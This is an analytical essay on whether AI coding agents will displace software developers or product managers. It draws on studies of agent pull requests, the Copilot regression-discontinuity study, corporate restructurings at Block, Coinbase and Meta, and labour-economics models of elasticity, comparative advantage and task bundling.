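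Most software that companies pay engineers to build is different. In a hospital, a bank or an aircraft, a mistake can lose money or kill people, and someone has to answer for it. An AI can't be fined or sent to prison, so Ewerlöf concludes that this must be a person, and that nobody can properly answer for a system they don't understand. This is the strongest argument for keeping developers, because it would hold even if agents wrote excellent code.

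The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. Directors answer for work they couldn't do themselves, and most companies depend on software that none of their staff has read. They rely on tests, contracts, insurance and the supplier's reputation. Someone accountable for a system needs some way of knowing that it works, and reading the code is only one way. With Bun, Sumner read much of the new version's code but far from all of it, and relied on automatic checks and AI reviewers for the rest. But Sumner had written the original and kept the new version close to it, which supports Ewerlöf's point about understanding. Ewerlöf presents the essay as opinion, based partly on four years of building with AI.

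Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo, expects agents to take over the later stages too, and sorts the work of making software by how soon that will happen:

- already collapsed in cost: writing code;
- going soon: reviewing and maintaining code;
- next: putting software into live use, and scaling it up for more users;
- possibly safe: deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good, and making software a pleasure to use.

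Voss's main evidence is how quickly AI models have improved. On tests built from bugs in real projects, the best models went from fixing about 50% to about 95% in two years. On harder tests designed to stop models from relying on answers they saw in training, the best models fix about 59%.

Records of agents' pull requests are closer to everyday work. The 84% merge rate for Claude Code's pull requests to open-source projects suggests that agents can already do a good deal of routine maintenance. The merge rate was lower on a harder project. Microsoft used GitHub's autonomous agent for ten months on the millions of lines of core code in .NET, its platform for running programs. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535. The summary gives the success rate as 67.9%, which presumably leaves out requests that were still open.

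The agent succeeded most often at cleaning up and removing old code (84.7%) and least often at making code run faster (54.5%). It did well on mechanical tasks with clear limits and struggled with decisions about system design. Proper setup instructions raised its success rate from 41.7% to about 71%. That improvement seems to come from the developers' own knowledge, though a team only has to write such instructions once.

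These figures support Voss more on maintenance than on review. A merged pull request shows that a person accepted an agent's code, but not whether an agent could have made that decision. The .NET team found that its bottleneck had shifted from writing code to reviewing it, as the formula suggests. It also found that the agent's tests could be wrong in the same way as its code, so a passing test doesn't always mean the code is correct.

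The best evidence for AI review comes from Bun, where Claude's reviewers caught serious faults in code that had compiled, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Still, 19 faults got past both the reviewers and the tests, and Sumner had to check that the reviewers were doing their job.

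If Voss is right about the order, developers' remaining advantage in review and maintenance is temporary, and the work left at the end is closer to what product managers and designers do now. The exception is deciding what counts as good where that takes technical knowledge. Almost anyone who deals with customers can decide how an invoice should look, but deciding what counts as good for a payment system requires knowing which failures are possible and which are tolerable, and today mostly developers know that.

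## Does AI lower the skill needed to coordinate software work?

AI has made some coordinating work much easier, mainly writing things up and keeping track of them. It helps less with choosing what to build, settling disagreements and taking responsibility for the result. Several companies have started to merge or remove coordinating jobs anyway. The chief executive of the payments company Block says the change is working, but Meta has already asked some staff whether they would like to be managers again.

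### Seven coordinating tasks

Coordinating a feature such as the shop's invoice download involves finding out what users need, choosing what to build, specifying it, scheduling and tracking the work, resolving conflicts and answering for the result. AI can help with all of these, but much of the evidence on how well it does so comes from companies describing their own tools.

An agent can learn part of what users need by reading every support message and counting how many ask for invoices. *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company* (Gothelf, 2026) describes an employer whose staff use an agent to check an idea against competitors' products, the company's own data and a set of invented customers, and then sketch the feature within minutes. Gothelf, who writes about product design and heard this from a relative, adds that the agent always finds the idea viable, in which case it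 can't help anyone choose between ideas.

Laboratory results also carry over least to choosing what to build. In the drawing experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5 picked the better of two drawings about as well as people did, but it had a target picture to compare them with. A shop deciding whether to add an invoice download or speed up its checkout has no such target.

AI can write a long specification in seconds, but it can't include a fact that nobody has recorded, such as the business customers' wish for one file a month. Brodzinski's worry that people will stop reading these documents also applies here.

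Scheduling requires estimating how long the work will take. METR found that a model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of METR staff's. If staff estimated two days for a job, the model's estimate might be anywhere from less than one day to six. That is good enough for a rough plan, but not for promising a customer a date.

Tracking progress suits AI best, because software teams already record most of what they do. An agent can read the issue tracker and pull requests and report that the invoice download has been waiting three days for review. A manager no longer has to ask around or call a meeting to find out.

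Conflicts are harder for AI to handle. Suppose a salesperson has promised the download by Friday, but the developer wants to fix the code that calculates tax first. AI can set out the options, but both people have to accept the decision and work together afterwards. Even Dorsey and Botha, who propose handing most of a company's coordination to AI in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, leave "trust dynamics" and "the feeling in a room" to people.

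Being accountable for results takes some courage as well as information. Another of Gothelf's examples is a feature that earns $1 million a year and costs more than that to support. An AI could calculate the loss, but no one at the company wants to propose scrapping the feature.

### Two ways coordination could get easier

Lowering the skill needed can mean that coordination becomes easy enough for developers to do themselves. Suppose a company has eight developers and one product manager, who spends 16 hours a week writing up, scheduling and tracking work, and 24 hours talking to customers and choosing between requests. If AI cuts the 16 hours to four, 28 hours remain, or three and a half a week for each developer, which they could probably fit in. But eight people would then be talking to customers and making choices separately, and somebody would have to reconcile those choices, which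 adds coordination work.

It can also mean that people with less training can fill the coordinating jobs. The shop could promote someone from the support desk, who already knows which customers want invoices, and use AI to draft the specifications and keep the schedule. Developers would gain nothing from this, and product managers would face more competition for their jobs, as would any developers who hoped to move into product work.

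There are signs of both. The newsletter Product Tapas describes a user researcher at LinkedIn who saw an opening for a product manager, learned the necessary skills with the company's AI tools and got the job. This is a single secondhand account, and a user researcher already knows a lot about customers. There is much more evidence on developers.

### Developers with Copilot did less project management

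Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied the effects of GitHub giving Copilot free to people who maintain popular open-source projects. GitHub ranked projects with a secret formula and used a cut-off to decide who got free access. Developers just inside and just outside the cut-off should be much alike apart from that access, so comparing them, a method called regression discontinuity design, comes close to a randomized trial.

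The researchers had weekly records of 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Near the cut-off, free access changed how maintainers divided their activity on GitHub:

- coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44% of all activity to about 49%;
- project management fell by 10 points, from about 40% to about 30%.

The changes were largest in the first year and later settled at around 2.5 for coding and 8 for project management. Developers with free access also worked in smaller groups, with 17 fewer collaborators against a baseline of 22. The shift towards coding was greater among people with fewer followers, less time on GitHub or other signs of lower ability.

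The drop in project management looks too large for Copilot alone to explain. Free access raised the share of developers near the cut-off who ever used Copilot from about 10% to about 16%. If that 16% had all stopped doing project management, the average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points (16% of 40%). Use grew in the second year, which may explain some of the rest, but projects on either side of the cut-off may also have differed in other ways. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, since Hoffmann and colleagues found the same shift with two other methods and among developers who used a company email address.

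"Project management" also has a narrow meaning in this study. It covers opening, labelling, assigning and closing items in a project's issue tracker, organizing project boards, and reviewing other people's pull requests, which companies normally have developers do. It doesn't cover interviewing customers, setting a budget or appraising staff.

Copilot didn't do this work for them, because at the time it was an autocomplete assistant. Hoffmann and colleagues think developers with Copilot solved more problems alone, so they had less need to ask colleagues for help or assign them tasks. In the shop, a developer who builds the invoice download without help would create no handoffs for an engineering manager to arrange. Fewer handoffs could mean fewer engineering managers, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggest AI could flatten hierarchies. They also speculate that managers who gave up coding when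 they were promoted might return to it.

The results imply much less about product managers. Spending less time sorting bug reports doesn't show that a developer can judge which features customers will pay for, and the developer may not use the time saved to find out.

### Andrew Ng's two arguments

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, first argued that AI would help product managers. In *AI Product Managers Will Be In-Demand*, he compares code and product decisions to cars and gasoline. When cars became cheaper, people bought more of them and needed more gasoline. Likewise, if building software becomes cheaper, companies will need more people who can decide what to build.

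Ng says a typical company has between four and ten engineers for each product manager, and expects that ratio to fall. The ratio can fall without the number of product managers rising. Suppose six developers and one product manager produce 12 features a month, and AI makes each developer three times as fast. If the company still wants 12 features, it needs two developers and one product manager. If it wants 36, it needs six developers and three product managers. The ratio falls from 6:1 to 2:1 in both cases, but the number of product managers rises only if the company wants more software.

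Another weakness of the gasoline comparison is that developers can make product decisions, while cars can't make gasoline. Ng partly concedes this, saying that engineers might "step in to do some of this work".

Ng made that possibility the main point of a later letter, *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*. Some teams had moved from eight engineers per product manager to as few as one, and Ng noticed that communication between engineers and product managers had become the bottleneck. Suppose an agent can build the invoice download in an hour, but the developer has three questions for the product manager, such as whether a refund should appear on the original invoice. If each answer takes half a day, the feature takes a day and a half longer. A developer who knows the customers well enough to answer the questions can finish the same morning.

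Ng therefore finds that the fastest teams have engineers who can do some product work. Ng also encourages product managers to learn to build, and calls both paths promising. The letter covers teams of roughly two to ten people and leaves the coordination of larger teams for another time.

Hoffmann and colleagues seem to contradict the first argument, but they measured how individuals divide their time, while Ng is describing what a company needs in total. Hoffmann and colleagues model coding and project management as substitutes, so developers do less managing when coding takes less effort, whereas Ng treats building and deciding as complements. A company could need more product decisions even if each developer spends less time on the issue tracker.

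### Product engineers and product sense

A product engineer is a developer who also decides what to build. At the shop, a product engineer would talk to the business customers, decide on the monthly file, build it with an agent and check whether anyone used it. Laurie Voss's essay *We are all Product Engineers now* takes its title from the role. The argument for the role is that developers know what is easy or risky to build, and that nothing gets lost between hearing the customer and directing the agent because one person does both.

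Ng's *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills* argues that AI tends to automate the parts of a job that are easiest to verify, which leaves developers more time for choosing a technical design and helping to decide what a product needs. Companies have traditionally given that work to senior engineers, and people get better with seniority at fitting many pieces of work together. A developer with ten years' experience may therefore move into this work easily, while a beginner loses the coding tasks without yet being able to do the others.

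The main objection is that product sense, the judgement of what customers will find useful and pay for, is a separate expertise, and developers often overrate theirs. Gothelf quotes Andrew Ambrosino of OpenAI, who called it "a terrible idea" to drop the product role and make everyone a builder. His comparison was "you can use Excel, but you cannot work on the finance team." Pragmatic Institute's *Should You Flatten Your Product Roles?* also urges companies to be cautious, though the firm trains product managers and would lose business if the role disappeared.

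Developers may overrate their product sense because feedback on product decisions is slow. A coding mistake usually shows up within minutes, when a test fails. A poor choice of feature may not show up for months, and a developer who never looks at the usage figures may never learn of it. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed even after doing the tasks, and product decisions give much weaker feedback than completing a task does.

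But this evidence is indirect, and product managers get the same weak feedback. Gothelf cites a 2019 finding by the software company Pendo that customers rarely or never used 80% of the features in the average product. Developers didn't choose most of those features alone. If product managers' record is that mixed, a developer who talks to customers every week may be able to match it without being brilliant.

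### Does leading people help with directing AI?

Managers could have an advantage if leading people and directing AI take the same skills. In Anthropic's records, managers succeeded with Claude Code slightly more often than software workers, and Anthropic suggested that management skill might explain the difference. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested a similar idea at Harvard in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*.

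In the experiment, 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents. Half led the human teams first, and the other half led the AI teams first. Each team solved puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. The researchers split the clues among the members so that nobody could solve a puzzle alone. The leader had to question the followers, put the clues together and give the final answer.

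People who did well with human teams also tended to do well with AI teams, with a correlation of .67, or .81 after correcting for measurement noise. Some of that comes from puzzle skill. When Weidmann and colleagues adjusted for it, along with reasoning ability and typing speed, the corrected correlation fell to .69, which is still high.

A leader one standard deviation above average in skill solved 53% of the problems, while one equally far below average solved 10%. Better leaders asked more questions, and their teams took more turns in conversation, but the leaders didn't write more words. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning and of reading other people's emotions. Education and age made no difference. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results with human teams but not with AI teams.

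The experiment supports the idea that the skill carries over, but it doesn't show that managers have more of it than developers, because it didn't compare the two. Weidmann and colleagues argue that employers overlook many people who would lead well. A developer who asks good questions may be better at directing AI than a manager who doesn't.

Software work also differs from the puzzles, where the followers had the clues and the leader had to draw them out. With a coding agent, the person usually has the missing information, such as the tax rule or the customer's habits, and has to realize that the agent needs it. In prompting experiments, people often failed to do this. Asking questions is useful when an agent explains its plan or reports a fault, but the person also needs to know enough to judge the answers.

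### LinkedIn and Coinbase merge roles

LinkedIn has replaced its training programme for junior product managers with one for "associate product builders", who learn coding, design and product management together. It has also created a "Full Stack Builder" title with its own career ladder, open to people from any function, according to *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"*, a Lenny's Newsletter interview with Tomer Cohen, then the company's product chief. LinkedIn's job advert, *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, describes the role as "a blend between Product Manager, Designer and Engineer". Applicants submit a working product instead of a résumé, according to the podcast Supra Insider.

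The programme is open to people with no product experience, but it raises another barrier by requiring them to show that they can build something. It doesn't fit neatly into either reading of "lower skill", because each recruit has to learn parts of three jobs.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went further in May 2026, when it cut 14% of its staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*, reports that the company is getting rid of "pure managers" and keeping "player-coaches", who lead people and also do the work themselves. Each leader will manage at least 15 people. Some teams may consist of one person directing agents, "with engineers, designers and product managers all in one role" (Coinbase, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

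Chief executive Brian Armstrong reasoned that "layers slow things down and create coordination tax", but he also blamed a downturn in cryptocurrency. Companies have reasons to emphasize AI rather than weak business when they explain layoffs. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that investors punish layoffs that follow business problems and reward those that promise efficiency.

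### Block removes its middle managers

Payments Dive reports that Block, which owns Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its workforce, in February 2026. Chief executive Jack Dorsey and venture capitalist Roelof Botha explained the plan in an essay soon afterwards. They argue that companies have layers of managers to pass information up and down because one person can lead only a few others directly. They say that because Block's staff work remotely and leave written records of nearly everything, an AI system can continuously track what people are building and what is holding them up, and share this with everyone directly.

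Dorsey and Botha divide the remaining staff into specialists who build, people who own a particular problem for a period such as 90 days, and player-coaches who build and also develop others. They write, "There is no need for a permanent middle management layer."

They want AI to take over some product decisions as well. In one example, the system detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal shortage of cash and offers it a short loan before the owner asks. They write of this and a similar case, "No product manager decided to build either solution." When the system can't put together what a customer needs, the gap goes on the list of things to build. But people decided to offer loans in the first place, and the method depends on Block's records of millions of payments. The invoice shop has no comparable data on what its customers want.

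According to the essay, the plan is at an early stage and parts of it will probably break. In August, Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey believed the company was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone. In November, Block raised its profit forecast for the year, partly because of strength at Cash App and steady consumer spending, according to Shaju and Srivastava (2026) in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*.

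Block's third-quarter gross profit rose 22%, and its adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending, and notes that loan losses are rising. The results show that Block could make deep cuts without its business collapsing within nine months. They don't show whether AI is coordinating the company well, because a lending boom would have raised profits under the old structure too.

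### Meta asks some staff to manage again

Meta planned something similar on a larger scale. According to a Reuters investigation summarized in *The Pulse* (Orosz, 2026), in January 2026 its leaders drew up Project Organization Transformation, which would have shrunk many teams by 60% and had AI do much of their daily work. Mark Zuckerberg called off the second round of cuts hours before the first began in May. The first round still removed about 10% of staff, and a disproportionate share of those who lost their jobs were managers (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*).

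Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled with the work that remained. Meta had also moved many engineers to labelling data for AI training, and some took with them knowledge that nobody else on their teams had. Orosz describes low morale and several failures in this period. In one, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI assistant to change the email address on it. Developers should look for this kind of fault in a password reset. But Meta cut staff, moved engineers and lost morale at about the same time, so it's hard to say which of these caused the failures, or how much the loss of managers contributed.

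By September, Meta was asking some former managers in its Applied AI division, whom it had moved into non-managerial jobs, whether they wanted to manage again. The division trains AI models and helps put them into products. The offer is voluntary and covers one division, so it only partly reverses the earlier moves. Fortune had reported in May that a new applied engineering team at Meta, probably part of the same effort, had 50 employees for each manager. Even if AI did all the tracking, a manager who talked with each of them for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours on those conversations.

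## Does being better with AI protect a worker's job?

Being better with AI protects a worker only if the employer still wants that much of the work and can't get it more cheaply from somebody else. A large productivity gain guarantees neither. Developers could be more skilled than product managers and produce more, and still lose jobs or pay.

Economists disagree about whether skill with AI protects a worker's job because their models make different assumptions about how much software customers want, how easily a company can divide a job, and how much supervision AI needs. Researchers have measured some of these things, but they have almost never compared developers with product managers.

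### Will customers buy enough extra software?

If AI makes software cheaper to build and a company cuts its prices, customers may buy enough extra software to keep the company's developers in work. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 1.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%.

Let A be the factor by which productivity rises. If the price falls in line with productivity, to 1/A of its old level, sales grow by a factor of A^ε. Each developer makes A times as much, so the number of developers changes by the factor

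A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1).

When productivity doubles, A is 2:

- at ε = 0.5, the factor is 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71, so jobs fall by 29%;
- at ε = 1, the factor is 2^0 = 1, so jobs stay the same;
- at ε = 1.5, the factor is 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41, so jobs rise by 41%.

Jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1, and a bigger productivity gain makes the change larger. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If that made each developer ten times as productive, jobs would fall by 68% at ε = 0.5 and more than triple at ε = 1.5.

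Many developers build software that their employer uses but doesn't sell. This software has no price, but the same reasoning applies to the number of projects the employer considers worth doing. Suppose the online shop has 20 ideas for new features, and six are worth what they cost to build. If AI halves the work in each, the shop needs as many developers as before only if 12 of the ideas are then worth building. If nine are, it needs a quarter fewer developers, and if 15 are, a quarter more.

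The formula is too optimistic for developers in one respect, because software companies also pay for servers, salespeople, support staff and product managers. If developers account for half the cost and become twice as productive, the total cost falls by only a quarter. At ε = 1.5, sales rise by 54%, but the company needs 23% fewer developers. Developer jobs would hold steady only at an elasticity of about 2.4. Staff whose productivity hadn't changed, possibly including product managers, would have 54% more work. Andrew Ng had this outcome in mind when he predicted rising demand for product managers.

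In the past, software sales have grown fast enough that companies needed more developers even though each one produced more. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) divided the inflation-adjusted output of American software by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year.

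Those growth rates would suggest an elasticity of about 2 only if falling software prices had caused all of the growth. Some of it must have come from richer customers, smartphones and the spread of the internet, which would have raised sales even if prices hadn't fallen. Bessen also calls the recent figures only suggestive, since they cover three years.

Bessen draws a warning from the textile industry. In the 19th century, machines removed most of the labour from making cloth, the price fell, and people bought so much more that employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had full closets, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Software employment could follow the same course if customers stop wanting new or better products.

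*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues that demand for software is still far from its limit. It contrasts software with food, of which people can eat only so much, and notes that a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code. However, the new apps that Demirer and colleagues counted in 2025 and 2026 did not increase total use. Apps compete for people's attention in a way that software inside a car or a hospital doesn't, so demand for apps may reach its limit sooner than demand for other software.

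More software may not mean more developers, either. Voss, quoted by Willison, expects the whole job to become finding out what people want, which is closer to a product manager's work. The essay on software engineers argues that non-developers are unlikely to do that job. It says the barrier to programming was judgement, not syntax, which is why FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL never brought programming to everyone as enthusiasts had promised. But a person still had to write exact code in each of those languages and doesn't have to with an agent, which weakens the comparison. The low elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues estimated, 0.25, shows that AI output needs human effort to go with it, but not whether that effort has to come from developers.

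The formula also treats all developers as alike. If a company with ten developers needs only seven, it will probably keep those who work best with AI, so an individual can gain protection even as the group shrinks. That advantage lasts only while the skill is scarce, and it shrinks as more developers learn to direct agents well. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* presents a model in which using AI requires special expertise. In that model, a larger supply of people with the expertise raises the productivity gains but softens AI's effect on wage inequality.

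### Why the slower builder might build

A worker can also be better at a task and still not be the best person to do it. In the made-up example below, a developer and a product manager can each spend a week building features or writing specifications.

| | Features a week | Specifications a week | Specifications given up for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before AI | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
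| Product manager before AI | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Developer with AI | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Product manager with AI | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |

The developer is better at both building features and writing specifications, with or without AI. But whoever builds a feature gives up other work they could have done in that time. Before AI, the product manager gave up one specification for each feature and the developer gave up half of one, so the developer had what economists call a comparative advantage in building. With AI, the product manager gives up slightly less than the developer, so the comparative advantage in building shifts to the product manager.

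Suppose their company needs four specifications a week. Before AI, the product manager would write all four while the developer built 10 features. If they swapped, the developer would spend four days of a five-day week on the specifications and build two features on the last day, while the product manager built four features, for a total of six. With AI, the company would get 12 features from the usual arrangement and 12.4 from the swap.

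No company would reorganize for an extra 0.4 of a feature. The more important change is that swapping them used to reduce output by four features a week and no longer reduces it, so there is no longer a kind of work that only a developer can do economically.

The result depends on AI speeding up the product manager's building far more than the developer's. In the table, AI makes the product manager 2.5 times as fast at building and the developer 1.2 times as fast. The comparative advantage moves only if the first factor is more than twice the second. If agents instead took the developer from 10 features a week to 30, the developer would give up only a sixth of a specification for each feature and should build all week. If AI let the product manager write eight specifications a week instead of four, the product manager should stay with specifications.

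Nobody has measured these speeds for product managers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work alongside a person multiplied commits by about twice as large a factor for the least active developers as for the most active. That is close to what the example requires, but everyone in the data already wrote code.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) describe three ways AI shifts comparative advantage. It can speed tasks up, simplify them or automate them entirely. In the table, AI mainly makes the developer faster, while it makes building simple enough for the product manager to attempt. If agents automated building completely, the difference between 12 features and 10 would no longer matter.

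Higher pay makes the developer's position less secure. Suppose the developer earns $6,000 a week and the product manager $3,000. Before AI, a feature cost $600 in the developer's wages and $750 in the product manager's, so the developer was cheaper. With AI, it costs $500 in the developer's wages and $300 in the product manager's. The developer would have to accept $3,600 a week to match the product manager's cost.

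Before AI, an employer could justify paying the developer 2.5 times as much as the product manager for building. With AI, the developer is worth 20% more than the product manager at building and 25% more at writing specifications. Comparative advantage implies that everyone will have some useful work, but not that they will keep their old wage. Employers might also narrow the pay gap by bidding up the pay of product managers who can build. Companies seldom cut current employees' pay, so the change would probably show up in new offers and unfilled vacancies.

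Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, show how such changes can help some workers and hurt others with the same job title. In their model, each worker has a different mix of skills and must do every task in the job. When AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who specialized in it loses, while a colleague whose strength is dealing with clients gains by spending more time with them. People who avoided the profession because they were bad at document processing can now enter it.

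Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from the wages they earned and the occupations they chose in a long-running American survey, then projected the effects of language models. In their projection, workers in highly exposed office jobs who excel at processing information leave and lose pay, while those who excel at coordination and customer work stay and earn more. People who switch into the exposed occupations gain the most.

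By analogy, a developer who chose the job because they were good at writing code would lose, a developer who is good with customers would gain, and a product manager who couldn't build software because they couldn't code might gain most. But Freund and Mann's main results concern office and administrative work, and they hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, which leaves out demand.

Comparative advantage can also be a poor guide to who should do each step when AI does several in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person then checks only the final result, so adding a neighbouring step to the chain requires no extra checking. Suppose a developer can write a better test plan than the agent in 20 minutes, and needs 30 minutes to check a finished feature. The agent succeeds 95% of the time with the developer's plan and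 90% with its own. If the developer checks each attempt until one passes, checking takes about 32 minutes on average (30 ÷ 0.95) with the developer's plan and 33 minutes (30 ÷ 0.90) with the agent's. The developer would spend 20 minutes writing the plan to save less than two minutes of checking.

The steps in building software follow one another directly, which suits handing AI long chains of them. Much of a product manager's work alternates with conversations, so a company can hand over less of it at a time. The researchers found that, among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, those where such tasks were scattered used AI for fewer of those tasks. Their measure of scatter is rough because an AI model put each occupation's tasks in order.

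### Can a company split the job?

In the example so far, a company can assign building and specifying separately, but most jobs combine tasks that are hard to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The company can keep the job whole and let AI assist, or it can have AI do that task alone and pay a person only for the other. The choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks.

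If the tasks in a job are cheap to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over a task and the worker's job shrinks. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If the tasks are expensive to separate (a strong bundle), AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them, and the worker keeps a share of the revenue.

Suppose building a feature involves two tasks, writing the code and checking it. A developer paid $80 an hour spends one hour directing an agent and two hours checking its code, which costs $240. If instead the agent works alone for $10, someone paid $50 an hour can do the two hours of checking, but first has to learn how the surrounding system works. Splitting the job this way saves money if that learning takes less than 2.6 hours. It might take half an hour for a page that lists last month's orders, so splitting the job would save money there. For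 the shop's payment code, it could take weeks.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why a job's bundle of tasks may stay with one worker. First, customers' needs can be hard to predict, so nobody knows in advance which requests are safe to send to AI. For example, a complaint about a duplicate order might need a refund or a redesign of the payment code. Second, doing one task can make a worker better at another, as reading the patient's record helps a radiologist read the scan. Third, when AI drafts work and a person signs off on it, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for everything.

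All three apply to developers who maintain a large product. But the link between tasks may weaken if developers learned to check code by writing it and agents now do the writing. For small internal pages, little besides habit keeps the tasks in one job.

For product managers, writing up and tracking work looks like a weak bundle, which fits Cagan's observation that companies are phasing out product owners. Choosing between the salesperson's promise and the developer's warning is harder to remove. Garicano argues that somebody has to hold "residual decision rights", the authority to settle matters that no contract or process foresaw, and that the company must be able to blame or fire that person. But a company can still give this authority to fewer people, as Coinbase and Block did, and some of those people also build.

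A profession may shrink even when its remaining work pays well, as happened with travel agents. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and American travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

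The tasks that AI doesn't take over can become more valuable because workers have more time for them. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains a model by Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so doing one task badly makes the whole result worse. Suppose a developer divides 40 hours equally between five tasks, and quality rises in proportion to time. If AI takes over three, the developer can spend 20 hours instead of eight on each of the other two, and does each 2.5 times as well. Together, these two gains multiply the quality of the result by 6.25, so the result is better overall even if AI does its three tasks only 55% as well as the developer did.

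Quality rarely keeps rising in proportion to time spent, so the real benefit would be smaller. Imas also points out that a company gains most from automating the last remaining task in a job, because it can then eliminate the job. A worker could therefore become steadily more valuable until shortly before the company replaces them.

Garicano thinks the danger is that companies will learn to separate tasks more cheaply. In a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he warned that if coordination becomes cheap, only shells of jobs will remain, which many more people can fill for less pay. He also said there is a lack of good research on which bundles of tasks will survive. For software, that would require knowing how long an outsider takes to learn enough about a system to check an agent's work, which nobody has measured.

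### Was the lost task the hard part?

Even if the job isn't split up, pay depends on which tasks AI removes. Autor and Thompson (*Expertise*, 2025) argue that when a job loses its expert tasks, less skilled people can do the rest, so more people enter and pay falls. When it loses its simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

They compare two American jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost tasks that required some knowledge, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

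| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, and the same pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task was by the words in its official description, treating rare words that usually appear in one field as a sign of specialist knowledge. Their model assumes that demand is elastic, but they accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies needed no more of their output.

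Writing code is the expert task for a developer who mostly turns other people's designs into code. If AI agents take over that task, the model predicts lower pay and an influx of newcomers, who could include product managers. For a senior developer who designs systems and is responsible for failures, writing code is closer to a supporting task, and losing it should raise pay. Pay could therefore fall for one developer and rise for another on the same team, even if the first is the better coder.

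Product managers would gain if AI took over only write-ups and tracking, because the work left to them, choosing what to build, is harder. Their pay could fall if AI also became good at choosing what to build and they were left running meetings.

Autor and Thompson also found, as a separate effect, that occupations that lost many tasks tended to shrink. When a job loses its expert tasks, newcomers therefore add to its numbers while the smaller amount of work reduces them. American statistics distinguish programmers, who mainly write code, from software developers, who also design. According to the essay on software engineers, programming has been shrinking for two decades and pays much less than software development, so the loss of work seems to have outweighed any influx.

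The model also ranks all expertise on a single scale, so anyone who can do a hard task can do every easier one. Freund and Mann don't make this assumption, and their approach is more realistic for this question. A developer may understand payment systems but not what customers want, and the reverse may be true of a product manager. If coding and product judgement are different skills, removing the need to write code lets product managers build software without making it easier for developers to decide what to build.

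### Keeping the senior job and losing the junior one

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models companies that redraw jobs as technology changes. A worker's pay depends on the most expert task in the job, so having an expensive person do simple work is wasteful. But whoever takes over part of the work has to reconstruct what the previous person knew. Companies divide the work to balance the wasted pay against the effort of reconstruction.

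Suppose a senior developer on $120 an hour would take five hours to write a routine piece of code, at a cost of $600. A junior on $50 an hour would need six hours, plus an hour and a half of the senior's time for explanations, for a total of $480, so the company gives the work to the junior.

Now an agent can write the code if somebody who knows the system directs it for an hour. The senior can do that for $120. Explaining the task to the junior would still cost $180, so the company wouldn't give the junior the work even if the junior were brilliant with the agent and worked for nothing. The senior keeps a job that combines judgement with directing the agent, and the junior's job disappears. Gans concludes that the bundling that protects a top job can also eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

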